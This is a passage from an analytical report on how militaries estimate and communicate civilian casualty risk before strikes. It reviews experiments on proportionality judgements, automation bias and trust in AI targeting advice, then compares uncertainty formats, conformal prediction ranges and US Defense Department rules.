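Maathuis's table supports Dorsey here. When Maathuis counts psychological harm as a form of injury, the number of proportional cases falls from 34 to 30 out of 54. The companion paper uses simulations and significance tests to establish a drop of about seven percentage points, but simple division gives the same result, since four out of 54 is 7.4 percent. The weapon and the military advantage stay the same in those four cases. The verdict changed because of a choice about what to include in the estimate, made before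 any commander weighed the harm against the advantage.

Calculation can also widen the range of harms considered. In the same example, Maathuis used a calculation to include a kind of harm that casualty estimates usually omit. An officer with two minutes and no checklist could easily forget trauma, or families who lose their homes. A written list at least lets a lawyer see what is missing. Dorsey's worry is most serious for harm that is large but hard to count, such as a district losing its water supply. Zając's database would cover that loss only if someone had entered the right pumping station, and a commander who sees an estimate of zero casualties has little reason to ask about the water supply.

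## Experiments on how people use numbers and machine advice

Experiments can test parts of Dorsey's concern about anchoring. Researchers have asked officers how many civilian deaths they would accept for a given target, compared officials who read probabilities as words with officials who read them as numbers, and measured how often people follow bad advice from a machine. None of these experiments gave a commander a real collateral damage estimate, so their results apply to targeting only by analogy.

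### One headquarters, many limits

*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment on how far experts agree about proportionality. The participants were 234 American and Israeli officers, 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, and 960 members of the American public. Each read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. The descriptions stated that there was no less harmful way to achieve the same result, so participants had to judge only proportionality.

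Participants who accepted the target as lawful could forbid any civilian deaths, allow almost any number, name a maximum, or say they had no reasoned answer. Officers and academics mostly avoided the two extreme answers, as people who understand the rule should. Those who named a maximum gave these limits:

| | Officers | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, median | 50 | 125 | 47.5 |
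| Headquarters, middle half of answers | 30 to 200 | 50 to 500 | 10 to 100 |
| Air base, median | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Air base, middle half of answers | 20 to 100 | 15 to 100 | 12 to 100 |

The means are much higher but not very useful, because one extreme answer can distort them. The mean for the 99 officers who named a number for the headquarters was 11,448, and a single answer of one million would be enough to produce a mean of roughly that size.

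If planners told these 99 officers that the attack on the headquarters would kill 100 civilians, at least a quarter would approve it and at least half would refuse. If the correct estimate were 60, the mistake would change the decision only for officers whose limits lie between 60 and 99, who are at most a quarter of the group. For this target, the decision depends more on which officer receives the estimate than on whether the estimate is moderately wrong.

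Officers and academics tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, while the public did not reliably do so. Officers with combat experience answered much like those without it. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American ones, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. The survey took place years before the war in Gaza, and officers' personal views are a poor guide to the limits their commanders later set.

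*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, concludes that civilians can't count on the rule to protect them even when both sides try to follow it. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the scenarios, though, since one officer may have imagined a headquarters whose loss would end the war, and another a headquarters with a backup nearby. Officers in a real campaign know the plan that gives a target its value, and they can consult lawyers and superiors. This probably narrows the range of their judgments, but nobody has measured by how much.

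Sulitzeanu-Kenan had hoped that experts would help the team determine how many civilian deaths a given military gain could justify. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he told the institute. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar there, concluded that the law should focus on how a force reaches its decision and how it investigates the harm afterwards. That is more practical than waiting for experts to agree, but two forces could follow the same careful process and still set different limits, one at 30 deaths and the other at 200.

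### Officials who read numbers were more cautious

Intelligence agencies have long worried that exact numbers mislead readers. A 2007 US intelligence estimate avoided numerical probabilities because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. Both rules assume that readers treat precision as a sign of confidence and so think "65 percent" rests on better evidence than "likely".

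Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers create an illusion of rigour in national security decisions, because they knew of no earlier direct test. They reasoned that if numbers do have this effect, officials who read them should be more willing to approve risky actions, or should react more strongly to both good and bad odds. These officials should also be less willing to wait for more information.

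The participants were 407 officials on advanced military courses, mostly US officers around the rank of colonel, and 1,458 members of the public. They read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some saw the odds in words and others in percentages. In the hostage case, analysts thought it "very likely" (80 percent), "likely" (65 percent) or an "even chance" (50 percent) that the hostages were at the suspected site. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting.

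The clearest result came from 199 officials who read only the middle version of the hostage rescue:

| | Odds in words | Odds in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the rescue | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting | 3.14 | 4.11 |

Officials who were given numbers were less keen to act and more willing to wait, the opposite of what the agencies feared. The public also became more cautious. Numbers did not clearly increase support in any of the optimistic versions.

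The other 208 officials read all three scenarios, and on average the numbers did not significantly change their support. Their support for the drone strike, the scenario closest to this report's subject, fell by only 0.08 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that numbers make officials reckless, but weaker evidence that numbers make them careful.

People may have been more cautious when given a number because they read "likely" as meaning more than 65 percent, so the odds were worse than they had imagined. This can't be the whole explanation, since public support for the hostage rescue also fell when "even chance" became "50 percent", although the scenarios contained other probabilities too.

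The experiment also didn't test false precision in the strict sense. Friedman and colleagues rounded every percentage to a multiple of five, so they compared "65 percent" with "likely" but not with "64.7 percent". They didn't vary the quality of the evidence behind a number to see whether officials noticed, either. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) separates the probability that a judgement is true from the confidence analysts have in reaching it. A probability of 50 percent could describe a coin toss, where further study is useless, or a house that nobody has watched yet, and a commander should treat the two cases differently.

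In a second experiment, officials and members of the public themselves estimated how likely various statements about world affairs were to be true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate participants. Friedman and colleagues suggest that someone who is nearly sure starts at 100 percent and comes down only to 95 or 90, whereas the official phrase "very likely" covers anything from 80 percent up.

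For collateral damage estimates, this suggests that some errors may come from the analyst rather than the commander. If an analyst turns a hunch that a house is empty into "95 percent", the commander may interpret the number sensibly and still approve a bad strike. Training may help. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of instruction significantly improved their assessments of uncertainty.

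### Random advice about whom to shoot

One fear is that people will defer too much to machines, which psychologists call automation bias. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is called algorithm aversion.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) reports striking evidence that people defer to AI advice. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone in two experiments, which the Houston Herald says involved 135 and 423 people. They briefly saw eight photos of targets marked as friend or foe, then had to decide quickly which targets to attack. An AI gave a second opinion on each target, and participants could then change their minds. They knew the AI could be wrong but not that its advice was random.

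UC Merced's *Study*, the university's account of the work, reports that participants' first choices were right about 70 percent of the time and their final choices about 50 percent. Copying the AI's random advice every time would also score 50 percent, so listening to the AI removed the advantage participants had gained from their own memory. The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reports that two-thirds of participants let the AI influence their decisions.

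Following the advice was not necessarily foolish. Suppose a participant is 70 percent sure that a target is an enemy, and believes the AI is right 80 percent of the time. If the AI identifies the target as a friend, the chance that it is an enemy falls to

*(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37*

and holding fire makes sense. The mistake is to believe in the 80 percent without evidence. Participants never learned whether their final choices were correct, so they had no way to discover how bad the AI was. Commanders who receive casualty estimates that nobody compares with actual deaths have the same problem.

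The first group were undergraduates, and real operators don't usually identify targets from a photo they glimpsed moments earlier. But UC Merced says the team first showed participants pictures of civilians and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and that most of the evidence from interviews and surveys afterwards suggested that participants took the task seriously. The result is best read as a warning about people who have little other information.

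### Cadets and the public

In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the same problem on a larger scale by surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries. They published the results in 2024 and repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

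Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

In the 2022 survey, overtrust in AI depended on how much people knew about it. The pattern resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and were warier of it. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the young members of the public agreed.

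The cadets were also less likely than the public to make a mistake because of the AI's advice. In the easier trials with AI advice, they switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so nobody could have made this mistake. Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

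Military training may explain some of the difference, but so may skill. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after adjusting statistically for practice scores, sex, age and knowledge of AI. But the cadets also took the survey three years after the public, when people had seen far more of what AI gets right and wrong.

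Kahn and colleagues conclude that distrust was a bigger problem than overtrust, because both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This conclusion looks doubtful. The 236 cadets each saw five easier aircraft, 1,180 in total, and the AI advised on 44 percent of those, or about 520. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice, even those in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Keeping a correct answer would then count as rejecting the advice.

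People can still die when operators distrust a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

The cadets did respond to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when it was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The advisers described as tested were no more likely to be right than the others, so the cadets were trusting a label, although Kahn and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of well-placed trust. Outside the laboratory, such a label ought to be some evidence of reliability, but a commander would need to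 know what the testers had measured, because a thoroughly tested system could recognise vehicles well and still be poor at counting people in houses.

### Israeli personnel trusted people more than software

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, is the largest of these studies of military personnel. The researchers built a close copy of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

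Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

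This evidence matters because legal scholars often assume that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But a preference for human sources doesn't show that people check the machine's recommendations well enough. Suppose 60 of every 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, and participants approve 80 when the proposals come from people and 70 when they come from software. They trust the software less, but they still approve at least ten of its proposals that they should have refused.

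According to the abstract, explanations made participants evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully and reduced their resistance to the software. Less resistance is an improvement only when the software is right. If the extra detail in an explanation reassures people whether or not it is accurate, it has much the same effect as the precision that worried the intelligence agencies. To test for this, researchers would have to include some wrong recommendations with convincing explanations and count how many participants caught them.

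Other work also casts doubt on the idea that people automatically defer to machines. *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, describes realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force. Its findings suggest that people may give an AI tool's data no weight at all. In *Algorithm aversion*, Collins quotes an earlier study of forecasting, which found that experienced professionals relied less on algorithms than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

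### What carries over to real targeting

The military experiments are more relevant to targeting than Holbrook's because their participants had some of the training that targeting requires. On that evidence, soldiers do not normally trust machines blindly when they can examine a case and decide freely. In real targeting, one or both of those conditions are often missing.

The cadets' low error rate comes only from the easier trials, in which they could check the advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder trials from that analysis because one of the identifying features was hidden. A commander judging an estimate of how many people are asleep under a roof is in roughly the position of the cadets in the harder trials, or of Holbrook's participants, who had a fading memory of a photo. Training and high stakes can't help much if the commander has nothing to compare the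 number with.

Better software may also make people less watchful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool can still let fewer errors through. If a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and people catch 60 of the errors, 40 get through. If a better tool is wrong in ten cases and people catch only one, nine get through. The danger is that the better tool becomes less accurate when conditions change, for example when the enemy starts hiding among displaced families, while its users still catch only one error in ten.

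The West Point experiment covered only mistakes people make by following wrong advice. It did not measure how often people fail to act because a machine gave no warning, as may have happened with Maven before the Minab strike.

The time pressure in the experiments was also brief. The cadets had seconds for each aircraft, but the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes. An analyst in a long war might review targets for 12 hours a day for months, and see more and more recommendations that turned out to be fine, as far as anyone checked. Caution seen in a 12-minute survey may not last under those conditions.

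Incentives seem to be the biggest difference between the experiment and real targeting, since no participant had a superior demanding more targets. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that people deliberate less when a force measures success by the speed and scale of its targeting. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility in teams of people and AI, argues that layers of software can nudge or even coerce operators into complying with an algorithm's assessment. An officer may distrust the software as much as the participants in *Black Box Warfare* did but still approve its recommendation, because clicking to approve is easier than explaining a refusal. This would reconcile the experiment with the reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza.

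Incentives could also undo the caution that Friedman's officials showed when they read numbers. Those officials had no casualty threshold to meet. Under a threshold of 10, an estimate of 9 means the strike needs no further approval, which gives the commander a reason to stop asking questions. An experiment could test this by giving officers the same strike file with and without a threshold and counting how many ask where the estimate came from.

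Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about deference. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. Armies have often held back because they couldn't find or strike everything, and software removes that limit. With Yuval Shany, another Israeli legal scholar, Shereshevsky has explored a stricter rule under which an AI-assisted strike would be presumed unlawful if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. This would stop one officer from accepting 200 deaths where another accepts 30. But planners could get around the rule by lowering their estimates, so it would protect civilians only if someone independent checked the estimates.

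## Ways to report uncertainty to a commander

A casualty estimate of 6 looks the same to a commander whether planners counted people walking through a door or guessed from the size of the roof. A single number also can't show how much the estimate would change if one of its assumptions were wrong.

In a hypothetical case, the target is a small block of flats with a weapons workshop on the ground floor. Planners believe 24 civilians are inside, estimate that a quarter of them would be casualties, and report 6. If the limit for local approval is 10, nobody more senior reviews the strike.

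Two worse outcomes are possible. The upper floors could collapse and kill or injure all 24 people. Or explosives in the workshop could go off and also bring down the building next door, where another 66 people live, making 90 casualties. Suppose the planners put the chances of 6, 24 and 90 casualties at 60, 30 and 10 percent. The most likely figure is still 6, but the mean is

*0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 24 + 0.1 × 90 = 19.8*

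and the chance of exceeding the limit is 40 percent. Almost half of the mean (9 of the 19.8) comes from the outcome with one chance in ten. The planners could give the commander all of this on half a page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | 6 (60 percent), 24 (30 percent) or 90 (10 percent) |
| Mean | About 20 |
| Chance of more than 10 | 40 percent |
| What drives the spread | Whether the upper floors hold, and how much explosive is in the workshop |
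| Excluded | A wrong identification, passers-by, and later harm such as a lost water supply |
| Age of the information | Satellite image: 9 days. Headcount: last night. Informant's report on the workshop: 3 weeks |
| Observation that would change the result | What the truck that arrives each evening unloads |
| Valid until | 6 a.m., when the shops next door open |

The mean is given as "about 20" because the 60, 30 and 10 percent figures are judgements, and a decimal place would imply more precision than they support. The lower half of the table may be the more useful half because it includes actions the commander can take, such as keeping a drone over the street until the truck comes.

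### What each format shows and how it fails

| Format | What the commander learns | What planners need | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A plausible low and high figure | Past errors, or expert judgement | It can leave out a rare disaster |
| Chance of exceeding a limit | How likely the harm is to pass a set figure | Probabilities, and a limit fixed in advance | It treats 11 and 90 casualties alike |
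| Separate likelihood and confidence | The odds, and how good the evidence is | Agreed terms, and a record of sources | Readers merge the two |
| Named scenarios | What could happen, and why | Knowledge of the target | Planners miss one, or a vivid one distracts from its odds |
| Expiry time | When to check again | The date of every input | People click past it |
| "Cannot estimate" | Where the evidence runs out | A rule for what happens next | Readers take it for zero |

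For the invented building, the result falls between 6 and 24 casualties 90 percent of the time, so planners could correctly report that as a 90 percent range, but it would leave out the scenario with 90 casualties. A range of 6 to 90 covers every scenario but makes 50 look like a reasonable guess, though no scenario leads to 50. Buildings tend to either stand or collapse, so casualties often cluster around a few widely separated numbers. When they do, a short list of scenarios describes them better than a range.

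The chance of exceeding a limit is the easiest format to build into an approval rule. For example, a force could send a strike to a senior officer whenever it has more than a 10 percent chance of causing more than 10 casualties. The invented strike would be sent because its chance is 40 percent, although its most likely figure is 6. But this format does not show how bad the worst case is. If the explosion would cause 300 casualties instead of 90, the mean would roughly double to 40.8, while the chance of exceeding 10 would stay at 40 percent. Someone also has to set the limit before seeing the estimates, because raising it from 10 to 24 cuts the chance of exceeding it from 40 to 10 percent.

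Describing scenarios requires the least data. For Hawija, the single line "the explosives go off and the blast reaches the homes" would have been enough. In Kabul, writing down "the driver works for a charity" would have given the drone crews something specific to check.

### Likelihood and confidence in separate sentences

US intelligence agencies have had a common standard for reporting uncertainty since 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203), in 2015. It covers intelligence analysis, which would include a judgement that a building is a weapons workshop, but it wasn't written for a targeting staff's casualty calculations.

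Analysts must express likelihood in one of seven set phrases, each tied to a percentage band, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) through "unlikely" (20 to 45) and "likely" (55 to 80) to "almost certain" (95 to 99). Confidence in the evidence is separate from likelihood, and the two must not appear in the same sentence. An analyst could write that a building is likely to be a weapons workshop and then, in a new sentence, that confidence is low because the judgement rests on one informant.

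The rule keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences because readers confuse the two. The National Intelligence University (NIU) reports that senior officials' questions revealed confusion when assessments combined them in one sentence. A commander who reads "likely, with low confidence" may take "likely" to mean "perhaps", although the analyst has already allowed for the weak evidence. Separate sentences don't fully solve this, because the guidance that NIU compared defines confidence in different ways. Source quality matters most in every definition, but some also include the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the risk of deception.

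Stating how far new evidence could move the odds would express low confidence more clearly. If a commander hears "about 70 percent, but a second source could move it to 40 or 90," waiting for the second source may be worthwhile, but if the estimate is "about 70 percent, and nothing we can collect today would change it," waiting is probably pointless.

The set phrases also work badly for reporting the chance of exceeding a limit. The invented strike has a 40 percent chance of causing more than 10 casualties, which an analyst could correctly report as "unlikely" under the standard. The same word would describe a 21 percent chance. Printing the percentage next to the phrase would fix this with almost no extra effort.

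Other parts of the standard would suit casualty estimates well. ODNI requires analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty, including how old the information is, and to state any assumption their argument depends on and what follows if it is wrong. They should assess plausible alternatives, particularly where an unlikely event would have a large effect, and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their judgement. A casualty estimate for Hawija written to this standard would have had to address the explosives at the target.

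### Expiry times and "cannot estimate"

The parts of an estimate go out of date at different rates. Blast data for a bomb stays valid for years, a building's function for months or years, and a headcount perhaps for an hour. The whole estimate should expire when its first part does. In one Gaza strike, a man who was at home at 8 p.m. had left by the time the bomb fell at 3 a.m. A two-hour limit on the headcount would have required someone to check again.

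For target databases, planners could calculate a limit from how often buildings change use. If 5 percent of them do so each year, the chance that a ten-year-old label is wrong is

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40*

and a force that tolerates a 10 percent chance would have to recheck every entry after two years. The 5 percent is invented, but an agency could measure the real rate by rechecking a few hundred random entries.

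Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the Minab strike, so an expiry time probably needs to block approval until someone either checks the target or gives a signed reason for skipping the check. Signing takes little time, and later investigators can see who made the decision.

If the form for the Hawija strike had required an entry for secondary explosions, "cannot estimate" would have been accurate and much harder to mistake for safety than a zero. A sensible rule would send a strike with that entry to a more senior commander, just as it would a strike with a high estimate.

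That rule would give hurried planners a reason to invent a number. Without any such rule, cautious staff could write "cannot estimate" every time and leave the commander with no estimate at all. ODNI's standard warns analysts against avoiding difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Planners who don't know the chance of an explosion could often still give a partial answer, such as the number of homes within 200 metres.

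### Ranges built from past errors

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for producing ranges that contain the true value at a guaranteed rate. The user chooses the rate, say 90 percent, and the method uses past errors to set the range's width. A higher rate requires a wider range. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes the method as a "wrapper" around an existing model, so a force could add it to its current procedure without changing planners' calculations.

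For an upper limit on casualties, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect, say, 99 past strikes that have both an estimate and a reliable count of casualties.
2. Subtract the estimate from the count in each case to get the error.
3. Sort the errors from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
4. Add that error to the new estimate.

If the errors from 99 past strikes are ranked from smallest to largest and the 90th is 14, an estimate of 6 for a new strike becomes "no more than 20". If the new strike is the same sort of case as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of landing in the first 90. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the original estimates were poor, though poor estimates produce large errors and therefore wide ranges.

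The method needs more records of past strikes to set an upper limit that holds more often. Nine strikes are enough for a limit that holds 90 percent of the time, but a limit that holds 99 percent of the time requires at least 99 strikes. With fewer than 99, the method can't set a finite limit at that level.

A refined version scales the errors, for instance by the number of people who normally live in a building. This gives a farmhouse a narrow range and a tower block a wide one, whereas the simple version adds 14 to the estimate for both.

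The guarantee covers how often the count stays within the limit, not how far the count can exceed it. In the tenth of strikes that exceed the limit of 20, the toll could be 21 or 200. The 90 percent rate is also an average over all strikes. The method would still meet its guarantee if 900 of 1,000 strikes hit isolated compounds and stayed within their limits, while the other 100 hit crowded streets and all exceeded theirs.

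Planners could calculate separate ranges for crowded streets, but the rarest kinds of target have the fewest records. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) studies a similar problem in classification software, where some classes are rare. In tests with simulated decision-makers, an adjusted method raised accuracy for the worst-served classes and lowered it only slightly for the best-served. This doesn't help with a kind of target that has no records.

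### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the new strike resembling the old ones. In Gaza, displaced families moved into the buildings that were still standing. If ten more people shelter in every building than before, and all of them become casualties, every error rises by ten. The limit of "estimate plus 14" then covers only strikes whose error would previously have been 4 or less. If 70 of the 99 old strikes had errors that small, the share of strikes within the limit falls from 90 to about 70 percent, while the display still shows 90.

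Errors from past strikes may not describe new ones if new software or a new approval limit changes which buildings a force attacks. Suppose 100 buildings each hold 12 people, and planners estimate 6 for half of them and 18 for the other half. The errors average to zero. But with a limit of 10, commanders approve only the buildings estimated at 6, so the estimate for every approved strike is too low. Past strikes approved under the same limit would contain this bias, so a method that corrects estimates using past errors would account for it. If the limit rises to 20, commanders can also approve the buildings estimated at 18, and the old errors no longer describe the new strikes.

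Missing records do more damage because they also make the method look successful. Suppose 69 of the 99 past strikes had an error of 3 or less and 30 had a larger one. In 21 of those 30, the force never found the casualties, perhaps because the bodies were under rubble, and recorded zero. Only nine large errors remain in the files, so the 90th-smallest error is at most 3. An estimate of 6 becomes "no more than 9", but that limit would actually hold for only about 70 percent of such strikes. If the force tests it against later records that miss casualties at the same rate, the limit will appear to hold about 90 percent of the time.

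American forces could not calculate a reliable range for total casualties from their own records, because those records leave out too many of the dead and injured.

They could build a record of errors for headcounts, though, without attacking anyone. Analysts would estimate from the air how many people are in several hundred buildings in a friendly town, and colleagues would then go door to door to count them. The resulting error range would be too narrow for war, because a town at peace differs from one under bombardment. It would still be a better starting point than having no error data, and headcounts are what planners got most wrong in several of these strikes.

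### Whether ranges help people decide

The experiments on people mostly involve image labelling, where conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels instead of a numerical range. An easy picture might get one label and a blurred one five. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the correct label equally often. The varying size apparently helped by showing people how hard each case was.

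*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) tested 600 people and found more mixed results. On easy images, prediction sets did no better than showing the AI's top answer or its top few, and sometimes did worse. They helped most with images unlike those the AI had trained on, especially when the set was small. This is hopeful for targeting because commanders most need help with unusual cases, though the hit rate is also least reliable in those cases.

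Later work gives more reason for caution. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets with the labels that several medical experts had given to the same images of cells. The sets reliably contained the correct class but often included classes that the experts thought unlikely. A casualty range could similarly contain the correct figure but also include figures that any experienced planner would dismiss, and commanders who notice this may stop reading the ranges.

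Two other studies tested single probabilities. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people an AI adviser for logic puzzles and found that well-calibrated confidence scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20 percent. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) showed three groups, 300 people in all, different kinds of AI output, with plain yes-or-no answers as the control. It found that AI with inaccurate probabilities improved people's own calibration. This may be because opposite errors cancel. If people tend to answer 70 percent when 80 is right, an adviser that exaggerates to 90 may pull them to 80.

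In targeting, it would be a mistake for a force to distort its numbers to make commanders respond correctly. The same numbers also go to lawyers, to senior officers and into the file, and not all readers would need the same correction.

None of these experiments used casualty ranges, and their tasks differ from a commander's. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* models two kinds of user: an expert who always recognises the right label if it is in the set, and a guesser who picks a label from the set at random. If a set of five labels includes the right one, the expert is always correct and the guesser is correct one time in five. A commander can't see how many people are under a roof, so the commander resembles the guesser when judging the headcount. But commanders don't have to pick one number from the range. They can also choose a different weapon or hour, and no study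 listed here measured whether a range leads them to do so.

### Choosing when nobody trusts the probabilities

Under deep uncertainty, two competent analysts could assess the same workshop and one put the chance of a large explosion at 2 percent, the other at 30 percent. Averaging the two gives 16 percent, which neither analyst believes. Decision rules for such cases are meant to find an option with an acceptable outcome whichever analyst is right.

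For the invented building, planners might compare three attacks by expected casualties:

| Option | Strong building | Weak building | Large explosive store | Mean at 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned bomb | 6 | 24 | 90 | 19.8 |
| Smaller bomb | 2 | 8 | 90 | 12.6 |
| Hit the delivery truck on an open road | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2.6 |

Suppose the commander decides that destroying the workshop could justify at most 30 casualties. The smaller bomb cuts mean casualties by about a third, but it could still set off explosives stored there, as happened at Hawija. If the limit of 30 applies to every scenario, only the attack on the truck meets it. That holds whether the chance of a large store of explosives is 2 or 30 percent, so the analysts don't have to agree on that probability.

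The truck has less military value than the workshop, though, so striking it might justify fewer than 30 casualties. The group could also load another truck next week. Options that are acceptable in every scenario often give up some military advantage, and commanders will reasonably refuse them when the target is important enough.

Both bombs have a mean estimate below 30 casualties. The two rules disagree because the mean gives a one-in-ten chance of 90 casualties a tenth of the weight, while the ceiling treats that chance as decisive. The law does not clearly require either rule. Applied literally, the ceiling would forbid nearly every strike in a city, since someone can always imagine a hidden basement full of families. Commanders therefore have to exclude far-fetched scenarios, which means roughly judging how likely each one is.

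Waiting is another way to deal with the disagreement. Suppose that two more hours of watching would show whether the truck delivers enough explosive to endanger the building next door. If it does, the commander calls off the strike. If it doesn't, the remaining outcomes are 6 and 24 casualties, with odds of two to one, and the mean is 12. Assume also a 15 percent chance that the group empties the workshop in the meantime. The strike then goes ahead 76.5 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.9), and the expected harm is

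*0.765 × 12 ≈ 9.2*

The commander gives up about a quarter of the expected military gain and avoids more than half of the expected harm. The balance would be quite different for a car bomb on its way to an airport, because many people could die if the commander waited two hours.

Delay helps only if the crew uses the time to watch for something that could change the decision, which the crews in Kabul did not do. With some weapons, the operator also has a short time after launch to steer the weapon away if a civilian appears.

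### What the Pentagon's rules require

The 2023 Department of Defense instruction tells assessors who cannot settle on a number of civilian casualties after a strike to give a lower and an upper bound, or the upper bound alone, where practicable. It does not require this for the estimate that the commander sees before the strike, when less is known and the number can still affect the decision.

The instruction requires commands to set criteria for positive identification in advance, covering the sources used and the appropriate levels of certainty about a target's location and function. It also requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to standardise the terms for levels of certainty across operations and intelligence doctrine, to improve targeting decisions and reduce misidentification.

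In 2024, the Joint Staff copied standard terms for confidence from its intelligence manual into its other manuals. The Department of Defense Inspector General judged this insufficient because doctrine is "official advice only" and no commander has to follow it. *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, a separate advisory from the same office, issued in February 2026, contains two recommendations, but the text is classified. Two staffs may therefore still report "high confidence" to a US commander and mean different things by it.

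The instruction goes further on hazards at the target than the method used for Hawija. Planners who reasonably expect "weapons-associated materials" or industrial hazards should analyse the anticipated effects with help from experts. The quoted phrase could well cover a car-bomb factory, but it appears in a passage about chemical, biological and nuclear material, so a command could read it more narrowly.

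The closest thing to a decision rule is a list of measures that commanders should consider as they see fit. These include looking for an alternative to an attack even when the attack would be lawful, setting a higher standard for identification, and choosing weapons that an operator can abort after launch or that have adjustable explosive power. Commands must also try to reduce misidentification, for example with red teams, groups whose job is to argue against the plan. A red team would be well suited to write the list of scenarios. The Army reopened a school for red teams in 2023 and later stopped paying for its instructors.

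The biggest gap in the records needed for conformal ranges is the estimate made before the strike. The instruction lists the minimum data that commands must keep on reviewed incidents, including the date, place, type of operation and assessed casualties, but not that estimate. The Pentagon could add it in one line as part of its review of the policy, which was due to finish by the end of 2026.

Proposals for military AI have focused more on human control than on how software should display uncertainty. If militaries adopted the legal review of decision software that the ICRC has called for, lawyers could refuse to clear a tool that shows a casualty figure without its age, its exclusions and a tested hit rate. Developers can supply the age and exclusions now, but they would first need reliable casualty counts to calculate the hit rate.

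### Objections

Filling in the form need not take long if software copies the dates and exclusions from the file. Troops under fire could get a version with three entries: the most likely toll, a plausible worst case and anything the planners couldn't check. Commanders would probably order extra checks after reading the form, since officials in Friedman and colleagues' experiment became more willing to wait when they saw numbers. Those checks take time, and officers may object to the delay, but it is an advantage when the target is fixed.

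Commanders may also ignore the ranges, especially if every strike carries the same "low confidence" label. A force can reduce this problem by tying a few entries to required actions, which works even when nobody reads the rest of the page. For example, an expired headcount could require a new look, and a high chance of exceeding the limit could require a call to a superior.

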